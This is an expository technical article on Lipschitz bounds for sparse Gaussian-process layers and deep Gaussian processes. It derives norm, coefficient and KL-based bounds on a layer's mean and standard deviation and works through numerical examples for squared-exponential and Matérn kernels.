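# Lipschitz bounds on Gaussian-process layers and the robustness of deep probabilistic networks to small input changes

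## Gaussian-process layers, stacked layers and Lipschitz constants

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Statisticians use GPs for regression and classification because the prediction at each input includes both a mean and a variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. A deep Gaussian process (DGP) stacks GPs like the layers of a neural network, with the output of each GP serving as the input of the next.

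A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves a little. In *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) use stacked GPs to segment brain tissue in medical scans. They rely on distances inside the network to recognise scans unlike those in the training set, so they want scans that are close at one layer to remain close at the next. The same property would protect a prediction against small corruptions of its input. Whether a GP layer has this property, and with what constant, depends on a few numbers inside the layer.

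### The kernel and its two parameters

Two functions determine a GP. The mean function gives the expected value of f(x), and modellers often set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and so fixes which inputs count as similar. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, describes the squared-exponential kernel as arguably the most common choice:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

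The kernel variance σ² = k(x, x) is the prior variance of the function at a single input, so it sets how far the function typically varies from its mean. The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated, and a shorter ℓ means the function changes more quickly with its input. The correlation between two function values, k/σ², depends only on the distance between their inputs divided by ℓ.

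The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the function values at x = 5 and x = 10. With a lengthscale of ℓ = 10, their correlation is exp(−25/200), or about 0.88. It falls to 0.04 with ℓ = 2 and to about 10⁻⁵⁴³, effectively zero, with ℓ = 0.1. For inputs a tenth of a lengthscale apart, the correlation is 0.995, which is the intuition behind the claim that similar inputs stay similar.

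Some authors leave out the factor 2. Popescu and colleagues write exp(−‖x − x′‖²/l²), so their l equals √2 ℓ. Confusing the two lengthscales makes a constant taken from their formulas wrong by a factor of √2. Many models also give each input dimension its own lengthscale.

Modellers usually choose the lengthscale ℓ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data under the model, but this fit can go wrong. According to *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026), too small a lengthscale makes the predicted mean drop back quickly to the prior mean between data points and makes the variance too large. The quick drop gives the mean a steep slope, so too small a lengthscale makes the layer less stable as well as less accurate.

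### What one layer computes

Exact GP prediction from n training points takes time proportional to n³. Sparse GPs avoid this by summarising the data through M inducing points, where M is much smaller than n. These are reference inputs Z = (z₁, …, z_M), and training finds an approximate posterior for the function values there: a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, give the resulting prediction at any input x. With a zero prior mean it reads

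mean: μ(x) = k_Z(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ m

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k_Z(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (K − S) K⁻¹ k_Z(x)

Here k_Z(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each inducing input, and K is the M × M matrix of kernel values among the inducing inputs. The product K⁻¹m is a fixed list of weights, so the mean is a weighted sum of M bumps, one centred on each inducing input. The inverse K⁻¹ corrects for overlap between neighbouring bumps. When two inducing inputs are very close together, K is nearly singular and the weights can become very large.

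The variance starts from the prior value k(x, x) = σ². Knowing the function exactly at Z would reduce it by k_Z(x)ᵀK⁻¹k_Z(x). Since the values at Z are uncertain, with covariance S, the term k_Z(x)ᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k_Z(x) is added back. Popescu and colleagues use the same split to distinguish uncertainty due to distance from the data (σ² minus the subtracted term) from uncertainty within the data (the term containing S). Far from every inducing point, k_Z(x) goes to zero, so the mean returns to 0 and the variance to σ².

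Both formulas depend on x only through the vector k_Z(x), because k(x, x) is constant for this kernel. A change in the input therefore affects the layer only by changing this vector.

The smallest possible layer makes a useful example. Put one inducing point at z = 0, with σ² = 1, ℓ = 1, m = 2 and S = 0.1. Then K = 1, and the formulas collapse to

μ(x) = 2 exp(−x²/2)

v(x) = 1 − 0.9 exp(−x²)

At x = 0 the prediction is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.32. At x = 1 it is 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.82.

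### Stacking layers, and predicting through the stack

Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, introduced the stacked model. Written as a composition, a DGP with L layers is

f(x) = f_L( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

with a separate GP for each f_l, its own kernel parameters and its own inducing points. A layer with several outputs uses one independent GP for each of them.

Prediction is harder than in a single layer. The output of f₁ at x is a Gaussian distribution, and the kernel of f₂ is a nonlinear function of its input, so the integral over all values that f₁ might pass on has no closed form. Salimbeni and Deisenroth sample instead. They draw a standard normal number ε₁ and compute

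h₁ = μ₁(x) + ε₁ √v₁(x)

They then treat h₁ as an ordinary input to the second layer, compute its mean and variance there, draw ε₂, and repeat this up to the last layer, where they keep the Gaussian without sampling from it. Each pass gives one Gaussian, and averaging the densities from many passes gives a mixture, which need not look Gaussian and may have several peaks. This sampling works because a sparse layer's mean and variance at x depend on x alone, so the sampler never needs the covariance between different data points. *Amortized Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2024) still uses this formulation.

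In the one-point layer above, the input x = 0 gives an output of 2.32 when ε₁ = 1 and 1.68 when ε₁ = −1. The second layer therefore receives a spread of inputs even when the original input is unperturbed.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth also replace the zero prior mean of the inner layers with a linear function xW, because a layer with zero mean tends to send many different inputs to the same output. The matrix W is the identity when input and output have the same dimension, and otherwise a projection onto the main directions of the data. A Lipschitz bound on such a layer has to include the slope of this linear function.

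### Lipschitz constants

A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. That is a global constant. A local constant satisfies the same inequality only for inputs within some radius of a chosen point, and it can be far smaller. The mean of the one-point layer, 2 exp(−x²/2), is steepest at x = ±1, where its slope has size 1.21, so its smallest global constant is 1.21. Within a distance of 0.1 from x = 0 the slope never exceeds 0.2.

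Functions drawn from a squared-exponential GP are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, but Popescu and colleagues point out that this alone does not limit how much a function can stretch the distance between inputs. The function x², for example, is smooth but has no global Lipschitz constant.

The definition needs a distance on the output side as well. The output of a GP layer at an input is a distribution, and a common choice for comparing two distributions is the Wasserstein-2 distance (W2). Pair draws from one distribution with draws from the other so that partners lie as close together as possible; W2 is the root-mean-square distance between partners. For Gaussians with diagonal covariance, with mean vectors m₁ and m₂ and vectors of standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it has a simple form:

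W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖s₁ − s₂‖²

For the one-point layer at x = 0 and x = 1:

means 2 and 1.21, standard deviations 0.32 and 0.82

W2 = √(0.79² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.93

The two inputs are a distance of 1 apart, so no Lipschitz constant for this layer's output distribution can lie below 0.93.

W2 is also the root-mean-square difference between the sampled outputs at x and x′ when the sampler uses the same ε at both inputs. That difference is (μ(x) − μ(x′)) + ε(√v(x) −√v(x′)). With independent noise, two passes at the same input already give different outputs, so someone who tests a DGP by perturbing an input and sampling afresh will measure mostly sampling noise.

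### Three things a bound can be about

"The output stays close" can refer to the mean function μ, to the predictive distribution at each input, or to a function drawn from the posterior. These three meanings give different numbers for the same pair of inputs, as the table shows for x = 0 and x = 1 in the one-point layer.

| What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Mean function | 0.79 |
| Predictive distribution, in W2 | 0.93 |
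| Function drawn from the posterior, root-mean-square | 1.13 |

This order holds in general. W2 combines the difference of the means with the difference of the standard deviations, so it is at least as large as the difference of the means. A drawn function pairs the values at x with the values at x′ in one particular way, while W2 uses the closest pairing, so the drawn function's typical change is at least W2. A bound on draws therefore implies a bound on the mean, but the converse does not hold.

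Far from the inducing point, at x = 10 and x = 11, the mean is practically 0 and the standard deviation practically 1, so the mean and the predictive distribution are practically the same at both inputs. Yet a drawn function typically changes by 0.89 between them, almost as much as its own standard deviation. This is the kernel metric, the root-mean-square change of a draw from the zero-mean prior. Separate predictions at the two inputs miss this change because it depends on how the function's values there vary together, which the joint distribution describes.

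Lin describes pathwise conditioning, a way of drawing posterior functions that makes the reason clear. The method draws a function from the prior, compares it with the data, and adds a correction built from kernel values between x and the training inputs. The correction pulls the function towards the observations near the data but fades to zero far away, where the posterior draw keeps all the variation of the prior draw.

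A root-mean-square change is an average over the functions drawn from a Gaussian process. For any finite L, there is some probability of drawing a function steeper than L allows, so a bound on drawn functions has to come with a probability. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2018) bounds the probability that a function drawn from the posterior stays within a distance δ of its value at a test input throughout a region around that input.

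### Random changes and worst-case changes

A small input change may be random, like sensor noise, or chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. In high dimensions, the chosen change can do far more damage than a random one of the same size. For a linear function w·x in d dimensions, a step of length r along w changes the output by r‖w‖. A random step of the same length is usually nearly orthogonal to w, so it typically changes the output by about r‖w‖/√d, which is a fiftieth as much when d = 2,500.

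*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes such a case, in which a linear classifier's robustness to the worst perturbation stays at 0.1 whatever the dimension, while its robustness to uniform random noise is at least 15 times larger at d = 2,500. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too strongly curved. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations.

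A Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, so it covers the worst direction as well as random noise, though it is often very loose for noise. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) also considers the worst case for a trained GP's decision, over all perturbations within a compact neighbourhood of a test point. With GPs it is easy to confuse randomness in the function with randomness in the input change. The 2018 guarantee on drawn functions treats the function as random and the input change as the worst possible.

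Experiments can't prove that a small input change will stay small at the output, because a thousand harmless perturbations don't guarantee that the next one will be harmless. For a single layer, a proof requires a bound computed from ℓ, σ², Z, m and S, and a statement of whether it limits changes in the mean, the predictive distribution or the drawn functions. For a stack, the bound must also hold for the inputs that earlier layers actually pass on, and it must be small enough to exclude some output changes.

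## Bounding a layer's mean from lengthscale, variance and inducing points

The formula for a sparse GP layer's mean, μ(x) = k_Z(x)ᵀK⁻¹m, does not contain the covariance S, so a Lipschitz constant for the mean depends only on σ², ℓ, the inducing inputs Z and the vector m. Two such constants are easy to compute. The norm bound multiplies the steepness of the kernel by the norm of the mean function. The coefficient bound adds up the maximum slopes of the individual kernel terms that make up the mean. Which bound is smaller depends on Z and m.

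### The norm bound

The derivation starts from the kernel metric, the typical change of a prior draw between two inputs:

d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

Write r for the ordinary distance ‖x − x′‖. For the squared-exponential kernel,

d_k² = 2σ²(1 − exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)))

Since 1 − e^(−t) never exceeds t, it follows that

d_k ≤ σr/ℓ

This step's bound on d_k is almost tight for inputs a tenth of a lengthscale apart, where d_k is 0.0999σ and the bound is 0.1σ. At a full lengthscale, d_k is 0.887σ and the bound is σ. At larger distances, d_k levels off at √2 σ while the bound keeps growing.

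The next ingredient is a measure of the size of the mean function. Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all weighted sums of bumps Σ αᵢ k(·, zᵢ) and the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a finite sum is αᵀKα. The layer's mean is a sum of this form with weights α = K⁻¹m, so

‖μ‖² = αᵀKα = mᵀK⁻¹m

In an RKHS, the value of a function f at x equals the inner product of f with the bump centred at x. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is therefore the inner product of f with the difference of two bumps, and the norm of that difference is d_k(x, x′). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

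|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ d_k(x, x′)

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves this as Proposition 3.1 and describes it as folklore. Substituting the layer's mean for f and σr/ℓ for d_k gives the norm bound:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ (σ/ℓ) √(mᵀK⁻¹m) ‖x − x′‖

The bound holds for every pair of inputs in any number of dimensions. Because d_k levels off, the same argument also shows that no two values of the mean differ by more than √2 σ‖μ‖.

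Could a cleverer argument replace σ/ℓ by something smaller? Not if it uses only the norm. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, compute the exact Lipschitz constant of the map that takes an input x to the bump k(x, ·). For a kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′, written κ(x − x′), it is

√λ_max(−∇²κ(0))

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. It measures how sharply the kernel curves at its peak, and for the squared-exponential kernel it equals σ/ℓ. A direct check confirms that this factor is the best possible. In one dimension, the function (σx/ℓ) exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) has RKHS norm 1 and slope exactly σ/ℓ at x = 0.

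Cruder arguments give larger constants. *Anchored Stein Variational Gradient Descent Algorithm for Non-smooth Sampling* (2026) contains a bound derived by moving from x to x′ one coordinate at a time. These steps can add up to √d times the straight-line distance, so the constant has an extra factor of √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel input.

### What makes the norm large

The mean passes through the inducing values, since μ(zᵢ) = mᵢ, and it is the smoothest function that does so, in the sense of having the least RKHS norm. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain this result for the posterior mean of a noise-free GP in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. The sparse mean has the same formula, with Z and m in place of the data.

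This makes it possible to see how much each inducing point contributes. Suppose a layer already has some inducing points and mean μ, and someone adds a point z with value m_z. Inverting the enlarged matrix block by block gives

new ‖μ‖² = old ‖μ‖² + (m_z − μ(z))² / v₀(z)

Here v₀(z) = σ² − k_Z(z)ᵀK⁻¹k_Z(z) is the variance left at z when the function is known exactly at the old points. A new point whose value equals the existing mean there adds nothing, so increasing M does not by itself increase the bound. The bound grows a lot when the value differs from that mean and the new point is close to an old one, because v₀ is very small there.

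### The coefficient bound

A single bump σ² exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) has a slope of size σ²(r/ℓ²) exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) at distance r from its centre. The slope is steepest at r = ℓ, where it equals σ²e^(−1/2)/ℓ, or about 0.61σ²/ℓ. The mean adds up M such bumps with weights αᵢ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

(σ²e^(−1/2)/ℓ) Σ|αᵢ|

For the one-point layer with m = 2, this gives exactly the true constant, 1.21. The norm bound gives 2.

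The norm bound is never more than √e ≈ 1.65 times the coefficient bound, because no entry of K exceeds σ² and so αᵀKα is at most σ²(Σ|αᵢ|)². The coefficient bound can exceed the norm bound by an arbitrarily large factor, even with only two inducing points.

### Two inducing points

Take σ = ℓ = 1, inducing points at 0 and 1, and m = (1, −1). The kernel value between the two points is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, so

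K = [1, 0.607; 0.607, 1]

The vector (1, −1) is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1 − 0.607 = 0.393. Dividing by this eigenvalue gives

α = (2.54, −2.54)

mᵀK⁻¹m = 2/0.393 = 5.08

The norm bound is √5.08 = 2.25 and the coefficient bound is 0.607 × 5.08 = 3.08. The mean is steepest halfway between the points, where its slope has magnitude 2.24.

The norm bound is so close because this mean is a multiple of the difference between the two bumps, the only function shape for which Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality between these two inputs. The norm 2.25 times the kernel distance 0.887 is exactly 2, the drop from 1 to −1. The bound exceeds this drop only because it replaces 0.887 with the ordinary distance of 1.

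If the second point moves to 0.1 and the values stay the same, the mean has to fall by 2 within a distance of 0.1, so no valid Lipschitz constant can be below 20. The norm bound is 20.03, barely above this minimum, while the coefficient bound is 243. The table also includes m = (1, 1), where the two values are equal.

| Inducing points | m | Norm bound | Coefficient bound | Steepest true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
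| 0 and 1 | (1, −1) | 2.25 | 3.08 | 2.24 |
| 0 and 0.1 | (1, −1) | 20.0 | 243 | 20.0 |
| 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 0 and 0.1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The coefficient bound is as large as 243 because it does not account for cancellation. With the points 0.1 apart, the weights are about 200 and −200, so the mean is the difference between two large bumps that almost coincide. Their slopes nearly cancel everywhere, but the coefficient bound adds the sizes of the slopes. For a small spacing δ, the weights grow like 1/δ² while the true slope grows only like 1/δ, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 1.21ℓ/δ, which is 12 in the example. The norm bound avoids this because αᵀKα includes the signs of the weights and the overlap between the bumps.

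With m = (1, 1), the norm bound is looser. The mean is a single broad hump, and its steepest slope, 0.59, occurs outside the two points, at about x = −0.67 and x = 1.67. The RKHS norm depends on a function's height as well as its slope, so a tall, gentle hump has a fairly large norm. Both weights are positive, so adding up slopes loosens the other bound only a little.

Once K⁻¹m is available, computing both bounds takes almost no extra computation, and the smaller one can be used because both are valid. For a trained layer with many inducing points, some of which are close together but have different values, the norm bound will usually be smaller.

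The coefficient bound is also easy to make local. Within a ball of radius ρ around an input x₀, the distance to inducing point zᵢ stays between ‖x₀ − zᵢ‖ − ρ and ‖x₀ − zᵢ‖ + ρ. Replacing 0.61σ²/ℓ with the steepest slope of each bump over that range gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the ball. In the one-point layer, with x₀ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, this recovers the local constant of 0.2. Inducing points many lengthscales away contribute almost nothing to the local constant unless their weights are extremely large.

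### The connection with the training objective

The quantity mᵀK⁻¹m also appears in the objective used to train these models. As Popescu and colleagues write it for a DGP, training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the data minus one Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for each layer. The KL divergence measures how far the approximate posterior q(u) = N(m, S) over the inducing values lies from their prior p(u) = N(0, K). The standard formula for two Gaussians, multiplied by 2, is

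2 KL = mᵀK⁻¹m + [tr(K⁻¹S) − M − log det(K⁻¹S)]

Let λ₁, …, λ_M be the eigenvalues of K⁻¹S, which are all positive. The bracket equals Σ(λᵢ − 1 − log λᵢ), and every term in this sum is at least zero because log λ ≤ λ − 1. Hence

mᵀK⁻¹m ≤ 2 KL

and the mean's Lipschitz constant is at most (σ/ℓ)√(2 KL). Equality in the first line requires S = K.

In the one-point layer with m = 2 and S = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.70, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.32. The norm bound is 2, and the true constant is 1.21. The KL bound is looser than the norm bound, but it needs only the KL term, the kernel variance and the lengthscale, which a training program already computes.

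Training a DGP thus penalises one of the two factors in the norm bound but not the other, σ/ℓ. Dividing the lengthscale and all the inducing inputs by 10 leaves every entry of K, and therefore the KL term, unchanged, but makes the mean ten times as steep. Multiplying σ and m by 10 and S by 100 also leaves the KL term unchanged and makes the mean ten times as steep. Only the fit to the data and the response of neighbouring layers can discourage such changes.

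The penalty on the norm weakens relative to the log-likelihood as the data set grows, because the log-likelihood sums over all training points while the KL term enters once per layer. If a steep mean fits a large data set much better, training will produce one despite the large KL value. A low KL value after training is good evidence of a modest norm, but the training method does not guarantee a modest norm in advance.

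Exact GPs show the same pattern. According to *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, the data-fit term in the marginal likelihood, yᵀK⁻¹y for noise-free observations y, is the squared RKHS norm of the posterior mean. Choosing the lengthscale by maximum marginal likelihood therefore balances this norm against the log-determinant of K, without accounting for the slope itself.

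### Other kernels

The argument for the norm bound works for any kernel whose metric d_k grows at most in proportion to the distance r. Matérn kernels are the main alternative to the squared-exponential. They have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are, and they approach the squared-exponential kernel as ν goes to infinity. The three common cases are

ν = 1/2: σ² exp(−r/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: σ²(1 + a) exp(−a), with a = √3 r/ℓ

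ν = 5/2: σ²(1 + a + a²/3) exp(−a), with a = √5 r/ℓ

For ν = 3/2, the derivative of 1 − (1 + a)e^(−a) is ae^(−a), which is at most a. Integrating from 0 gives 1 − (1 + a)e^(−a) ≤ a²/2, so d_k² ≤ σ²a² = 3σ²r²/ℓ². The same steps for ν = 5/2 give d_k² ≤ σ²a²/3 = (5/3)σ²r²/ℓ². With σ = ℓ = 1, the square roots of these constants match the general formula of Reverdi and colleagues, who find √(ν/(ν−1)) for every ν above 1 and no finite constant for ν ≤ 1.

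| Kernel | Lipschitz constant per unit of RKHS norm | Steepest slope of one bump |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | σ/ℓ | 0.61 σ²/ℓ |
| Matérn-5/2 | √(5/3) σ/ℓ ≈ 1.29 σ/ℓ | 0.63 σ²/ℓ |
| Matérn-3/2 | √3 σ/ℓ ≈ 1.73 σ/ℓ | 0.64 σ²/ℓ |
| Matérn-1/2 | none | σ²/ℓ |

The norm depends on the kernel, so the middle column does not rank the kernels by how steep their trained means are. With inducing points at 0 and 1 and m = (1, −1), the Matérn-3/2 mean has a steepest slope of 2.44, compared with a coefficient bound of 2.47 and a norm bound of 3.41. For the squared-exponential kernel, the norm bound was closest to the true slope.

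Matérn-1/2 is a different case. Its bump has a sharp corner at the centre, and d_k² = 2σ²(1 − exp(−r/ℓ)) grows in proportion to r instead of r². The RKHS argument then yields only a square-root bound:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ σ‖μ‖ √(2r/ℓ)

This agrees with Fiedler's Theorem 4.6, which derives a square-root bound for functions in the RKHS of any Lipschitz kernel. (The corollary after it omits the factor ‖f‖, which the bound needs.) Such a bound is weak for small input changes, because shrinking the input change by a factor of 100 shrinks the permitted output change by only a factor of 10.

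The norm alone cannot give a better bound. The difference of two Matérn-1/2 kernel functions, scaled to have norm 1, changes by d_k between their centres. Its average slope over the distance r between them is therefore d_k/r, which grows without limit as the centres approach each other.

Nevertheless, the mean of a sparse Matérn-1/2 layer is Lipschitz, because it is a finite sum of bumps, each with a slope of at most σ²/ℓ. The coefficient bound (σ²/ℓ)Σ|αᵢ| is much tighter here than for the squared-exponential kernel. With m = (1, −1), the bound is 3.16 for points at 0 and 1, where the true constant is 2.16, and 21.0 for points at 0 and 0.1, where the true constant is 20.0. The corner in each bump makes neighbouring bumps more distinct, so the weights grow only like 1/δ as the spacing δ shrinks.

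These constants apply to the exact kernels. Some implementations speed up GPs by replacing the kernel with an average over a finite number of random features, such as cosines with random frequencies, which changes the constant slightly. Reverdi and colleagues measured this change on the interval (−1, 1), with 3,000 random draws for each number of features. The 90% quantile of the excess over the exact constant shrank towards zero as the number of features grew, for the squared-exponential kernel, the Matérn kernels and one based on a neural network. Whether this convergence always occurs is an open question, so a certificate for such a layer should use the layer's own random features.

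### Separate lengthscales, several outputs and a linear mean function

If each input dimension has its own lengthscale ℓᵢ, the squared-exponential kernel metric satisfies, with Δ = x − x′,

d_k ≤ σ √(Σ Δᵢ²/ℓᵢ²) ≤ (σ/ℓ_min) ‖Δ‖

so the shortest lengthscale determines the global constant. In the notation of Popescu and colleagues, whose kernel omits the factor 2, the constant σ/ℓ_min becomes √2 σ/l_min. Readers who need Matérn kernels with separate lengthscales should use √(ν/(ν−1)) σ/ℓ_min. The corresponding example in Reverdi and colleagues swaps the scale matrix for its inverse partway through and would point to the longest lengthscale instead.

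The middle expression in the inequality is often more informative than the global constant. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, one with lengthscale 0.5 and 99 with lengthscale 10. Per unit of norm, the global constant is 2σ, but the constant is only 0.1σ for a change in any one of the other 99 inputs and typically about 0.22σ for a change in a random direction. The high global constant comes from a single input, which a modeller can identify from the list of lengthscales.

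A layer with several outputs has a vector of inducing values m_p for each output p. If the outputs share a kernel and inducing inputs, collect the numbers m_pᵀK⁻¹m_q in a matrix G. Applying the norm bound to every weighted combination of the outputs gives a constant for the whole vector of means:

(σ/ℓ) √λ_max(G)

Summing the squared norms of the outputs gives the simpler but generally larger constant (σ/ℓ)√(trace G), which is at most (σ/ℓ)√(2 KL), where KL is the sum of the outputs' KL terms. For ten outputs with equal norms whose mean functions are orthogonal in the RKHS, the eigenvalue version is smaller by a factor of √10, while the two versions are equal if all ten outputs are identical.

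The linear mean function xW that Salimbeni and Deisenroth put in the inner layers adds a term of its own. For such a layer the mean is

μ(x) = xW + k_Z(x)ᵀK⁻¹(m − ZW)

so the bumps only have to account for the difference between the inducing values and the linear function. The Lipschitz constant is at most

‖W‖ + (σ/ℓ) √((m − ZW)ᵀK⁻¹(m − ZW))

for one output, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With several outputs, the matrix G takes the differences m − ZW in place of m. If the prior of the inducing values has the mean ZW, as it does when the linear function belongs to the layer's prior, the KL inequality carries over with the same replacement. When W is the identity and m = ZW, the layer on average returns its input unchanged, and the bound gives exactly 1. Any departure from the linear function raises the bound above 1, even if the bumps in fact flatten the mean.

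### Published bounds on the exact posterior mean

Researchers in control theory use a bound of the coefficient type for ordinary GP regression, without inducing points. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, consider N observations y with noise variance σ_n². They bound the Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean by

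L_k √N ‖(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y‖

where K is now the kernel matrix on the training inputs and L_k is the steepest slope of the kernel, 0.61σ²/ℓ in the squared-exponential case. The vector inside the norm contains the weights α of the bumps. Since Σ|αᵢ| is at most √N‖α‖, the coefficient bound with absolute values is never larger than theirs. The two are equal when all the weights have the same size. If one weight out of 100 dominates, their version is nearly ten times as large.

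Noisy data can make the bound of Lederer and colleagues very loose. Suppose 100 measurements all sit at the same input, half of them +1 and half −1, with σ = ℓ = σ_n = 1. The posterior mean is zero everywhere, but the bound is about 61 because it uses the absolute values of the weights, which are +1 and −1. The norm bound is zero because the weights cancel in αᵀKα.

The norm bound also grows more slowly with the amount of data. As Kanagawa and colleagues explain, the posterior mean in GP regression is the same function as the estimate from kernel ridge regression. It therefore minimises

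Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/σ_n² + ‖f‖²

over all functions f in the RKHS. The zero function achieves the value ‖y‖²/σ_n², so the posterior mean's norm is at most ‖y‖/σ_n and its Lipschitz constant at most (σ/ℓ)‖y‖/σ_n. For observations of bounded size, this grows like √N. Lederer and colleagues report that their bound can grow like N.

The looseness hardly matters for their purpose, which is to bound a GP model's error over a whole region so that they can control a robot arm safely. They bound the error on a grid of inputs and use the Lipschitz constant only to cover the gaps between grid points. If the constant is too large, they can make the grid finer, and the penalty grows only logarithmically. Someone certifying robustness cannot do this, because the sensor or the attacker determines the size of the input change. A constant that is ten times too large then makes the certified bound on the output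 change ten times too large.

*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) restates the same bound for this purpose, as Theorem 9, and *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) adopts it unchanged. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) instead bounds the slope of the prediction error, f(x) − μ(x), directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error has Lipschitz constant b√log(4ad/δ), where a and b depend on the kernel and d is the input dimension. The result assumes that the true function f is a draw from the GP prior. An inner layer of a DGP has no observed function to which this assumption could apply, and m is a free parameter of the training procedure. The norm and coefficient bounds do not need this assumption, since they hold for whatever m the training produces.

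## Bounding how a layer's uncertainty changes with its input

A small input change can alter a layer's prediction without changing its mean, because the standard deviation s(x) = √v(x) can change independently. In a DGP, the next layer receives μ(x) + εs(x). If s rises by 0.1 while the mean stays fixed, the next layer's input rises by 0.2 when ε = 2.

In classification, the effect of the standard deviation depends on the number of classes. A GP classifier computes class probabilities by averaging a sigmoid or softmax function over the Gaussian at x. With two classes and a symmetric sigmoid, the sign of the mean decides the class, and the standard deviation affects only the confidence. With three classes, the standard deviation can also change the predicted class. Suppose the GP outputs that enter a softmax are exactly 0 for classes B and C, while the output for class A has mean −0.3. If A's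 standard deviation is zero, its probability is 0.27, the lowest of the three. If the standard deviation is 3, A has the highest probability, about 0.39, and B and C have 0.31 each.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* bounds both the mean and the variance over a region around the test input, and contrasts this with an earlier guarantee for binary classifiers that used only the mean. In regression with a symmetric loss, such as squared error, a bound on the mean is enough because the mean is the best single prediction.

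### The standard deviation as a length

The kernel's feature vector at x, φ_x, is the function k(x, ·) regarded as an element of the RKHS. The inner product of φ_x and φ_x′ is k(x, x′), and the distance between them is the kernel metric d_k(x, x′).

*Connections and Equivalences between the Nyström Method and Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) gives a geometric reading of the sparse variance formula. Let P be the projection onto the span of the inducing bumps φ_z₁, …, φ_z_M. Then

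s(x)² = ‖φ_x − Pφ_x‖² + ‖S^(1/2) K⁻¹ k_Z(x)‖²

The first term is the variance left when the function is known exactly at Z. It measures the part of φ_x that no weighted sum of inducing bumps can reproduce. Only the second term contains S.

Both vectors inside the norms are linear in φ_x. Projection is a linear operation, and each entry of k_Z(x) is an inner product of φ_x with an inducing bump. Joining the two vectors end to end gives a single vector Aφ_x, where A is a linear map, and s(x) is its length. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of their difference, so

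|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖A(φ_x − φ_x′)‖ ≤ c d_k(x, x′)

where c is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector.

To find c, split a vector into a part orthogonal to all the inducing bumps and a weighted sum Σ aᵢφ_zᵢ. The map A leaves the length of the orthogonal part unchanged. The weighted sum has squared length aᵀKa, and A turns it into a vector of squared length aᵀSa. The largest possible ratio of aᵀSa to aᵀKa is the largest eigenvalue of K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2), so

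c² = max(1, λ_max(K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2)))

For the squared-exponential kernel, d_k is at most σ/ℓ times the ordinary distance, which gives

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (cσ/ℓ) ‖x − x′‖

Unlike the bound on the mean, this one does not involve m. By the same argument, the standard deviation is at most cσ, because φ_x has length σ.

Popescu and colleagues attribute the first term of s(x)² to distance from the data. The square root of this term obeys the same bound with c = 1, whatever S is. For a single layer, this limits how easily a perturbation can make an outlier look like familiar data. Lowering the square root from 0.9σ to 0.1σ requires moving the input by at least 0.8ℓ.

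### When c exceeds 1

A weighted sum of the inducing values, with weights a, has posterior variance aᵀSa and prior variance aᵀKa. So c equals 1 unless some weighted sum has a larger variance after training than under the prior.

In GP regression with noise variance σ_n², this can't happen at the optimum. For fixed inducing points, *Connections and Equivalences between the Nyström Method and Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* gives the best covariance as

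S = K (K + σ_n⁻² K_ZX K_XZ)⁻¹ K

where K_ZX holds the kernel values between inducing and training inputs, and K_XZ is its transpose. The matrix added to K has no negative eigenvalues, so aᵀSa never exceeds aᵀKa. In an inner layer of a DGP, training adjusts S by gradient steps through the later layers, and this formula does not apply.

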